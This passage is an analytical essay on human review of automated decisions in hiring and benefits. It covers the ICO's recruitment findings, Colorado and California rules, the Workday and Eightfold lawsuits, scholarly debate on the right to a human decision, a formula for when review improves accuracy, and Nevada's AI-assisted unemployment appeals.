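The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a tool that labels each candidate red, amber or green and lets the manager read everyone's answers. She is trained to review all the scores, but in practice she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the rejections of the low-scoring red candidates to be solely automated decisions, even though a manager clicked to reject them.

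The same manager can therefore make a human decision about one candidate and rubber-stamp a machine's decision about another. The employer can't use her work on the shortlist to show that she considered the people who missed it. It also can't rely on the experts who helped design the scoring, because they did so long before anyone applied. The ICO contrasts her with a recruiter who reads every candidate's score, answers and CV before deciding, which does count as meaningful involvement.

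The 16 employers are 43% of those contacted, but the ICO had looked for likely users of automation, so this is not an estimate for British employers in general. The exercise was voluntary, and the ICO examined procedures, not results, so it could not say how many good candidates the tools had rejected. It cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

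Employers who did not think they were making automated decisions had not set up the required safeguards, such as human review on request. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, many privacy notices described the tools only in general terms or referred candidates to a vendor's policy. Many employers had ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection, which they could adapt. All 16 agreed to act on the ICO's recommendations.

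An employer can comply either by involving a person properly in the decision about every candidate or by accepting that some decisions are automated and providing the safeguards. *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2026) predicts that many employers with large numbers of applications will choose the second option. In that case, most rejected candidates will get a person's attention only if they ask for it afterwards.

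Some candidates will not have even that right. Many employers start with yes-or-no "kill questions" about matters such as the right to work in the UK or a required qualification. The ICO says that rejecting someone for a wrong answer is not a "decision", because the software just enforces a fixed rule without evaluating the candidate. This makes sense for the right to work, which the employer cannot waive, but is less convincing for qualifications. A nurse with an equivalent foreign diploma may honestly answer "no" and be rejected just as a red candidate would be, but she cannot use these rules to get a person to look at her diploma.

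### Ten interviews for 87 applicants

A late review may achieve little, as an example from the Colorado Department of Law shows. In it, an employer uses software to pick 10 of 87 applicants. Suppose the employer wants one office manager, and the lowest score among the 10 interviewed is 71. One of the other 77 applicants scored 58 because the software counted the three years she ran her own shop as unemployment.

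The August draft allows 30 days for the notice and 45 for the review. If the notice arrives on day 30 and she replies the next day, she may not have an answer until day 76. By then, the employer could easily have interviewed the ten candidates and filled the job.

Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), written for employers, warned that the draft's pause during review could hold a vacancy open for about two months, and called this the most disruptive requirement in the proposal. That delay would also be hard on the ten people waiting for an answer, some of whom would take other jobs. Applicants cannot count on the job being held open while their appeal is reviewed.

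If the job is still open, a reviewer with decision authority can grant a late interview to an applicant who appeals. The employer then interviews 11 people instead of 10, so nobody else loses an interview. But the interview has to happen before the employer chooses someone, or it can't affect the decision.

If someone else has already accepted the job, the reviewer can still have the applicant's score corrected. Suppose it rises to 76, which would have earned her an interview. The correction is valuable if the employer will use the record again. Workday, a large vendor of personnel software, has a feature called Fetch that finds past applicants for new vacancies. If the employer uses a similar tool, the false gap in her work history could keep her from being considered for jobs she never hears about. If the employer discards its scores after each vacancy, the correction only confirms that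 she was right.

A guaranteed interview for the next similar job comes closest to restoring the applicant's lost chance to compete. A hospital that hires nurses every month could easily offer this, but it would mean little from a small firm that needs a new office manager once every five years.

If no similar job is coming up, money could compensate an applicant for the chance she lost. When ten people are interviewed for one job, the average interviewee has a 10% chance of getting it. If the job pays $10,000 a year more than she earns now, that chance is worth about $1,000 for the first year. But Colorado's act does not give her compensation for a lost chance, and she cannot sue under it.

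The act gives the reviewer the power to override the rejection but does not list what the employer must then do for the applicant. If the job has already been filled, an override may change only the record and leave the applicant with nothing.

Her review could help other people more than it helps her. If the software classified her self-employment as unemployment, it has probably made the same mistake with others, and the employer can check the remaining 76 files for it before using the tool again.

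Employers could also prevent many of these disputes by showing each applicant the jobs and dates that the software had extracted from her CV and letting her correct them before it calculated a score. That would have caught the missing shop and delayed the hire by a few days at most. It would not catch a fault in the scoring itself, so the employer could also announce provisional results and keep two extra interview places free for a week. If eight of the 77 asked for a review and each review took 20 minutes, the work would take less than three hours.

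### California's exception for tests of ability

California makes an exception for software that only assesses ability to do the job, and does so effectively and without unlawful discrimination. This exception can leave an applicant without any appeal, even if no person looked at her application.

A company that tests programmers by having them fix a piece of code has a sensible reason not to let applicants opt out, because it needs to know whether they can do this. Giving everyone the same test can also be fairer than letting each manager choose a favourite.

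The word "solely" excludes software that predicts how soon an applicant will quit, or how low a salary she will accept, because those predictions assess something other than ability. Personality tests are harder to classify. Patience may be part of the ability to teach small children, but an employer could describe almost any trait it likes as part of the ability to do a job. One employer in the ICO's examples receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs and tests applicants for traits it considers desirable.

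An applicant cannot easily check the requirement that the software works. She can ask how the software reached its result in her case, because the exception does not remove that right. But she cannot tell from her own result whether high scorers do the job better, or whether the tool rejects too many women. The employer makes the first judgement on both questions, and California's privacy act gives her no right to sue over that judgement. The exception does not cover dismissals, so an employee whom software selects for dismissal keeps the protections that an applicant may lack.

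### The Workday lawsuit

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has disabilities, sued Workday in 2023. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), he says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's tools, sometimes within hours of applying. He wants a federal court in California to find that the software discriminated against whole groups of people, and is not asking for anyone to review his applications.

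The main remaining theory is disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms one group more than others without adequate justification, intentionally or not. An applicant using it does not have to prove that her own score was wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using the theory to enforce civil rights laws, so private lawsuits now matter more.

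Workday argued that it was not these applicants' employer. The court let the case proceed because the company could be acting as an agent of the employers that use its software, as Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains. If that theory succeeds at trial, applicants could challenge a tool once instead of suing every employer that used it.

In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let the lawyers notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join the age claim. Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* reports that she thought a low score could count as a recommendation not to hire. More than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 she let claims under California law continue, along with a claim that the software used gaps in employment as a stand-in for disability. In July she refused Workday an early appeal of her ruling that job applicants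 can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The applicants want to sue as a class for race, sex and disability discrimination as well as age. They argue that individual lawsuits would be unrealistic because the case is so expensive and complex (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the existing group suing over age discrimination. If she agrees, its members will be free to sue on their own, but few could afford to. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

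The case against Workday is about three features that customers can choose to use. One compares a CV's skills with a job posting, another rates how well an application fits, and the third is Fetch. Workday's strongest argument is its claim, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), that there is "no evidence" the features affected the great majority of people in the age group. In their statements, the applicants described the same rejection or silence from 112 named employers that had turned on at least one of the features and nearly 500 that had not.

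A rejection alone is poor evidence that software caused it, since most applications fail anyway. But the comparison does not show that the features were harmless. That would require comparing how older and younger applicants fared when an employer used them. Workday says the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the company handed over did not include it. The applicants will also not get Workday's own bias tests, because a judge ruled in June that lawyer-client privilege protects them.

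Many applicants don't know that software scored them. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports that experts see this as a possible reason so few people have sued over these tools. Colorado's notices could help, because an applicant who received one would hold written evidence that a particular tool influenced her rejection.

Workday denies discriminating. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, it says that its tools look only at job qualifications and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated. Even if the applicants win, they would get money or changes to the software, probably years after other people took the jobs.

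### The credit-reporting lawsuit against Eightfold

A lawsuit against another vendor, Eightfold, could give applicants a way to correct their data before an employer rejects them. Two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, filed it in January 2026, and it is now in federal court in California. According to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026), they allege that Eightfold collected data on more than a billion workers and scored applicants from zero to five, and that low scorers were discarded before any person saw their applications. They allege that Eightfold produced the scores without following the rules for consumer reports, such as credit reports and background checks, but they do not allege that the scores were biased.

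The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires an employer to give an applicant a copy of her consumer report and tell her about her rights before rejecting her because of it. She can dispute an error with the company that produced the report, which generally has 30 days to investigate, and she can sue if the company ignores its duties. The employer does not have to keep the job open for those 30 days, but seeing the report beforehand gives her a chance to point out a mistake while doing so could still affect the result.

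In April 2026 Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports Eightfold's argument that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency. TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* agrees that selling database software does not make a company a reporting agency, and suggests asking who gathered and analysed the applicant's information.

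If an employer runs Eightfold's software on CVs that applicants submitted, Eightfold looks like any other software supplier. If Eightfold adds information it collected elsewhere and sells the resulting scores, it looks much more like a credit bureau. This distinction may not favour Eightfold, because Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) says the complaint alleges the second, including the use of data from social media profiles.

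The answer also affects Colorado's example of the 87 applicants. The employer in that example uses a consumer report, so it can add the state's required information to the notices it already sends under the federal act. Fisher Phillips cautions employers against assuming they can do the same, because many AI vendors deny being reporting agencies.

A victory would most help applicants whose records contain errors. The applicant who ran a shop could see the three-year gap in her record and dispute it. If the record were right but the software undervalued running a shop, she would have much less to dispute, because the act requires information to be accurate and complete but does not guarantee that it will be assessed fairly.

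### Workers who already have the job

People who lose their work can get it back more easily than applicants can get a job that has gone to someone else. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who work through apps, such as drivers and couriers, makes use of this difference. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

Under the directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. If an automated system supported the decision, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can request a review, and the platform must reply with specific reasons within two weeks. Drivers like those in the Amsterdam case against Uber would learn why they had lost their accounts without first winning in court.

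If the decision violated the worker's rights, the directive also requires the platform to correct it or, if that is impossible, pay adequate compensation. The platform must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which may include changing the system or no longer using it. The staff who oversee the system must have the authority to override it, and the directive protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing so.

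These rules are more useful than a right to review alone, but they have gaps. A platform could still have an employee approve suspensions she has barely read, though the suspended worker could use the written reasons to expose this. A worker in a country that missed the deadline generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Applicants for platform work are entitled to information about the systems used to select them, but only people already working have a right to a review. Extending the compensation rule to applicants would solve the largest problem in the Colorado example, where the reviewer can find a mistake but no longer has a job to offer.

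### Volume and cost

Employers use these tools because they receive far more applications than they can read. In the ICO's example of 10,000 applications for 100 jobs, spending five minutes on each would take one recruiter 833 hours, or about 22 weeks. That is just over eight hours per hire, which a large company could probably spare. But the applications arrive together, and reading them all within a month would take five or six recruiters. Those recruiters might also defer to the scores, as participants in the hiring experiments often did.

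Applications are also increasing because candidates can use AI to write and send them. Employers told the ICO that automation made hiring faster, brought better-prepared candidates to the final stages and improved staff retention. These are the employers' own reports, but the claim about speed is easy to believe. A quick, consistent process also benefits applicants, including graduates whose short CVs might not impress a recruiter.

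Reviewing rejections only on request could take less time than reading every application, but nobody knows how many candidates would ask. If 5% of the 9,900 rejected candidates asked and each review took 20 minutes, the reviews would take 165 hours. If half asked, they would take 1,650 hours, about twice as long as spending five minutes on every application at the start. Few people appeal against decisions on benefits or medical care, but job applicants might be more willing to ask for a review, because they have no existing payment to lose and could write the request with the same AI tools they used for the application.

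An employer can reasonably limit the work of handling appeals. It could ask applicants to base each appeal on a specific fact or reason, and then review together all the appeals that point to the same fault. It should not require applicants to prove that they would have got the job, since they cannot know how good the other candidates were.

Employers can also argue that a wrong rejection usually does little damage, since a typical applicant had only a small chance of getting the job and can apply elsewhere. That is true if other employers judge her independently. If ten recruiters each have an even chance of misjudging her, and do so independently, the probability that all ten misjudge her is about one in 1,000. If ten employers use the same tool with the same settings, that probability could be one in two. Workday says that its customers configure its features differently, which would reduce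 this risk. But where the settings are the same, a correction by one employer leaves the other nine rejections in place, and she will have to ask each employer for a review unless the vendor fixes the fault.

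## Whether individual human review is worth its cost

In July 2026 a committee of the Wyoming legislature discussed a draft bill to stop state agencies' AI systems from making consequential decisions on their own. According to Wyoming Public Media's *Lawmakers debate how to regulate government use of AI* (2026), Senator Chris Rothfuss wanted a "human as the last step", so that a person would catch mistakes before they did harm. Senator Tara Nethercott replied that agencies are responsible for their decisions however they make them. She thought it would be more effective to ban government use of AI or create a specific appeals process for the harm it causes.

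Under Rothfuss's approach, a person reviews every consequential decision, while an appeals process requires human review only when somebody objects. Legal scholars have criticized both, and the strength of their arguments depends largely on how many of the reviewed decisions are wrong and how often reviewers change a right decision to a wrong one.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He found little evidence that people can carry out the oversight required by any of these policies. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then expect the same staff to catch its mistakes, although Green argues that judging the quality of a prediction is harder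 than making one.

Green's evidence on overrides is weaker against appeals over disputed facts, because much of it comes from predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge who overrides a risk score may have no new facts to consider, but an official who reads the bank records of the claimant with the joint account does. Green also objects that a right to later review requires the injured person to ask for it, and the low appeal rates in Medicare Advantage support this objection.

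Green warns that a reviewer can make a bad tool look safe, and Detroit is an example. Police there arrested the wrong man after a facial recognition match that was clearly incorrect. The police chief blamed the investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Nobody should use such a tool for arrests, with or without a reviewer. But an agency can remove the reviewer and keep using the tool. Michigan's agency made most of its fraud findings without human involvement for nearly two years.

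Green does not want algorithms to decide alone either. He would make an agency prove, before it adopts a tool, that the tool suits the decision and that staff can oversee it. Researchers would test how well people make decisions with the algorithm, first with members of the public and then with practitioners. The agency would publish the results and need approval from the public or an elected body, much as city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, need the council's approval for surveillance technology. A reliable algorithm could make most decisions that follow clear rules. People alone would make decisions that need discretion if the algorithm is unreliable.

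This puts the burden of proof in the right place. A small county may be unable to run such a trial alone, but counties that buy the same product could share one. Legislatures have mostly kept requiring the human check without the trial. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes such provisions as a significant trend in US state bills, continuing into 2026.

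### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers whether a general right to have a person decide could be justified by overall accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the wish for individual treatment, or the effects on society. He finds none of these sufficient. He would still keep machines away from moral judgements and from questions where there is no good measure to predict. For other decisions, he proposes an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision. Calibration usually means that a model's probabilities match actual outcomes, so that 80% of the people it gives an 80% chance of qualifying do qualify. Huq's right would also cover due process, privacy and equality.

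One of his examples shows how a preference for human judgement can lead to worse results. Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human decisions in 2018 and found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

In a later essay, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* (Psyche), Huq argues that individual appeals could even increase errors. If wealthy parents challenge exam grades that were correctly low, and examiners give in to some of them, the grades become less accurate and less fair. He would rather have mandatory audits or an ombudsman look at the whole system. He also cites Michigan's 44% error rate when staff took part, but those staff applied the agency's own logic trees, so the rate is weak evidence about independent appeals.

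The main weakness of Huq's proposal is that it does not help the claimant with the joint account. Suppose DWP's model gives 1,000 claims a 96% chance of being over the savings limit, and 960 of them are. An auditor would find the model perfectly calibrated, even though the claimant is one of the 40 who are not over the limit. Huq himself recounts the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one person looked into the result.

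*Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for several versions of a group right to contest AI systems. Such a right could fill part of the gap between an audit and an individual appeal. People with joint accounts could challenge the rule that counts every balance in full, though someone would still have to work out each person's share.

### When review pays

Let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct, and *k* the share of right decisions that they spoil. Review then changes the share of right decisions by:

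gain = *e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *k*

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions, of which 400 (4%) are wrong, and its reviewers correct half of the errors they see. It could review every decision or only the 300 that people appeal. If 120 of the appealed decisions are wrong, their error rate is 40%.

| What the agency reviews | Right decisions spoiled (*k*) | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left | Gain in accuracy among reviewed cases |
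|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 decisions | 1% | 200 | 96 | 296 | 1.0 point |
| 300 appeals | 1% | 60 | 2 | 342 | 19.4 points |
| All 10,000 decisions | 5% | 200 | 480 | 680 | −2.8 points |
| 300 appeals | 5% | 60 | 9 | 349 | 17.0 points |

If reviewers wrongly overturn only 1% of correct decisions, reviewing every case leaves fewer errors than reviewing only appeals. But at 20 minutes a case, it takes over 3,300 hours instead of 100, or about 32 hours for each error removed, compared with less than two for appeals. If reviewers wrongly overturn 5%, reviewing every case makes the agency's decisions considerably worse, while reviewing only appeals still improves them.

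Review breaks even, correcting as many decisions as it spoils, when the error rate *e* equals *k* / (*c* + *k*), where *c* is the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct and *k* is the share of right decisions that they spoil. If *c* is 50%, the break-even error rate is about 2% when *k* is 1%, and 9% when *k* is 5%. Many programs that review every decision could have error rates below the break-even rate. Appealed decisions will usually have error rates above it if people mostly appeal when they know something is wrong. People who appeal also bring evidence, which should raise *c*.

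Huq's exam example shows when appeals fail the same test. If only 5% of the grades that parents challenge are wrong, and examiners give in to 20% of the unfounded challenges, then 100 appeals correct two or three grades and make 19 correct grades wrong. So his warning is sound for appeals that are easy to bring and depend on persuasion. It applies much less to a dispute over who paid money into an account.

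A middle course for Rothfuss's last step is to review every refusal but not every approval. At the 13% error rate that the inspector general estimated for Medicare Advantage refusals, with *c* still at 50%, review gains 5.6 points if *k* is 1% and 2.2 points if *k* is 5%. Reviewing every refusal would also cover people who never appeal. The gain would be larger if the reviewer phoned each person before confirming the refusal, though that would take longer.

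### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts all errors equally, but wrongly ending someone's only income can make them lose their home, while wrongly paying someone for a month costs the agency a month's benefit. An appeal reviewer who overturns a correct refusal usually causes a wrong payment, so counting errors equally tends to understate the value of appeals.

It also counts only the case under review. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* argues that contesting one decision can uncover systemic errors and save money in the long run. But somebody has to act on those errors once they are found, and the officials who ran Robodebt did not.

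Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, base the right to contest a decision on the due process tradition as well as on accuracy. They want this right in addition to system-wide regulation, so they can accept much of what Huq proposes. They classify ways of contesting a decision by whether the law sets fixed rules or broad standards, and whether it emphasises procedure or substantive rights. For example, Colorado's 45-day deadline is a procedural rule, while its requirement of "meaningful" review is closer to a standard. The EU's duty to compensate platform workers gives them a substantive right.

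Abiri makes a related argument that an accurate system can still lack legitimacy, meaning people's belief that those with power over them exercise it rightfully. Abiri cites research by Tyler showing that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when an authority gives reasons they can understand. But acceptance is a risky measure of a good appeal, because a polite hearing that never changes anything might persuade people to accept wrong decisions. This is close to what Green fears. The better reason to value a hearing is that someone has to answer the claimant's evidence, and the claimant can tell from the answer whether they did.

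Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle, and that automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be counted. They also concede that people often perform badly when reviewing an algorithm's output. If they are right on both points, a person should make such decisions from the start rather than review an algorithm's. *The right to human decision* (2026) distinguishes three possible rights: to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, to opt out of AI in favour of a person, and to exclude machines from certain decisions. Solove and Matsumi's argument best supports the right to exclude machines, while Kaminski and Urban's supports the right to contest, which is the only one of the three the formula applies to.

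### If AI becomes better than its reviewers

Better AI lowers *e*, the share of decisions the AI gets wrong, but does not automatically lower *k*, the share of correct decisions that reviewers spoil. If 50 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, and reviewers correct half of those but spoil 1% of the right ones, reviewing everything corrects 25 errors and adds about 100. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) argues that policymakers should weigh the harm of keeping things as they are just as they weigh the risks of AI. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* adds that the public's preference for human decisions may fade, and that people may come to ask for AI instead.

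This argument is strong against blanket review and will get stronger as models improve, but it is weaker against appeals. Suppose 15 of the 50 people with wrong decisions appeal, along with 25 people whose decisions were right. Then 37.5% of the appealed decisions are wrong, almost as high a share as before, even though the AI makes one-eighth as many errors. A more capable model also cannot take into account that half the money belongs to the claimant's brother if that information is missing from its input.

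A current AI model could phone every claimant whose payments are about to stop, request their bank records and read them in minutes, which few agencies have the staff to do. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), a study of what organisations told policymakers about challenging AI decisions, points out that if AI can make decisions, it might also review or remake them. But one submission in the study claimed an innate right to a final decision by a person.

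An agency could get most of the benefit of AI review without settling that dispute. It could let the AI grant appeals where the evidence is clear, and send every appeal it would refuse to a person with decision authority. DWP already treats requests for Universal Credit advances in a similar way. The AI would approve some payments wrongly, so staff would have to check a sample of its approvals.

Measuring accuracy also requires a standard for the right answer. The law sets one for a savings limit, but people disagree about questions such as whether a worker had good cause to quit. On those questions, a model that matches past decisions 99% of the time may be repeating a mistake that officials have made for years.

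### Nevada's AI-assisted appeals

Nevada has gone further than most in using AI for the appeal itself. Its employment department began working with Google in September 2023, when it had a large backlog of unemployment appeals. In the process described in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), an official called a referee hears the case by video, and software transcribes the hearing. The AI compares the transcript with earlier cases and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision for the referee to verify.

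*Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry from the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, states that referees "retain complete decision-making authority" and that its AI tool for unemployment appeals cut turnaround times by up to 75%. That figure cannot come from regular use. In March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the launch was still weeks away because the tool had not been accurate enough. In tests it had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed documents, but the department's director, Christopher Sewell, said these problems were fixed. *Wrong answers, faster*, a later opinion article in the same outlet, describes the $2.6 million tool as rolled out. Neither article gives results from live appeals.

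The AI takes about five minutes to draft a decision, and the human check adds 10 to 30. A case that used to take a referee three hours could take 15 to 35 minutes, while one that took ten minutes would take longer. In Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services says the savings appear only if the review is "very cursory". This is slightly overstated, because a referee who has just heard the witnesses can often check a draft faster than she could write one. But Shah is right about the pressure to rush reviews if managers plan staffing around the five-minute drafting time.

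Google's contract requires the tool to produce decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten. If 10% of the tool's drafts are wrong, and referees correct half of those and spoil 1% of the rest, about 6% of final decisions will be wrong. That is an improvement only if referees are wrong more often without the tool, which the 90% target does not measure. Amy Perez, who oversaw unemployment modernisation at the US Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that states should use such tools only after establishing that the tools are at least as good as a person. The same article cites tests in which legal research tools gave wrong or misleading answers 17% to 33% of the time, but those were 2024 products, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

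A referee's factual mistake is hard to undo. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer with Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court cannot replace a referee's findings of fact with its own. If the AI invents a fact and the referee signs off on it, the claimant may be unable to have it corrected in court.

Under the plan that Gizmodo described in 2024, a referee who disagrees with the draft revises it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. These investigations are a sensible way to improve the tool, but a referee with a long queue may sign a doubtful draft to avoid the questions. The department could remove that incentive by also investigating a random sample of agreements.

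It could also have referees write down their result and main findings before they open the draft. Suppose referees get eight cases in 100 wrong, the AI gets ten wrong, and their mistakes are independent. The referees and the AI would disagree in about 16 cases, which a second referee could decide, and both would be wrong in about one. But their mistakes will overlap because they rely on the same hearing, so the benefit would be smaller.

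### How to test a review process

An agency can measure *c* by planting errors. It copies closed cases with a known wrong outcome, changes the names, and puts the copies into reviewers' normal queues, making sure that no real payment depends on the result. If reviewers correct 50 of 100 planted errors, the true value of *c* is probably between 40% and 60%. The copies need complete files, including evidence that a claimant might send, because reviewers cannot be expected to find facts missing from the file.

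Measuring *k* requires many more planted cases, all with correct original decisions. If reviewers spoil one of 100, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. That range includes the values of *k* for both the helpful and the harmful blanket review in the table above. If they spoil ten of 1,000, the range narrows to roughly 0.5% to 2%. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 cases take about 333 hours, so a small agency might spread the test over a year or share it with other agencies.

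Planted cases may be easier or harder than real ones, so the agency should also use blind second review. A second reviewer decides a random sample of real cases without seeing the software's output or the first reviewer's decision. If the two disagree, a third person decides who was right. Unlike re-examining refusals that nobody appealed, this tests the reviewers as well as the original decisions.

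Many organisations will be tempted to count overrides instead, because the software records them automatically. Three offices that each review 1,000 decisions and override 18 show the problem:

| Office | Wrong decisions before review | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 200 | 18 | 0 | 182 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 18 | 38 |

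All three offices have an override rate of 1.8%. Office A has a good system and excellent reviewers, office B's reviewers approve nearly everything, and office C would do better without reviewers. A higher rate can be just as misleading. In the earlier examples, reviewers would reverse about 21% of the benefit appeals and 22% of the exam appeals, but the benefit reversals would make decisions much more accurate and the exam reversals would make them much worse.

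Override rates are more useful for comparing reviewers who receive cases at random. If colleagues override 4% of decisions and one reviewer overrides none in 500, the difference is almost certainly not due to chance. She may be approving decisions without reading the files, or a manager may have discouraged her from overriding. The agency still has to read some of her files, because her colleagues could be wrong instead. Green also recommends checking overrides for racial disparities.

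None of these measures shows whether reviewers can act on their conclusions, so the agency should record every reversal a reviewer proposes, who else had to agree, and whether the person's payment or status actually changed. If reviewers propose 60 reversals in a year and 55 take effect with only the reviewer's signature, reviewers have decision authority in practice. If 50 of the 60 instead go to a manager, who rejects 30, the manager is deciding, regardless of the job description. The agency should also ask reviewers in confidence about reversals they didn't propose because they expected a refusal, since these won't appear in any log.
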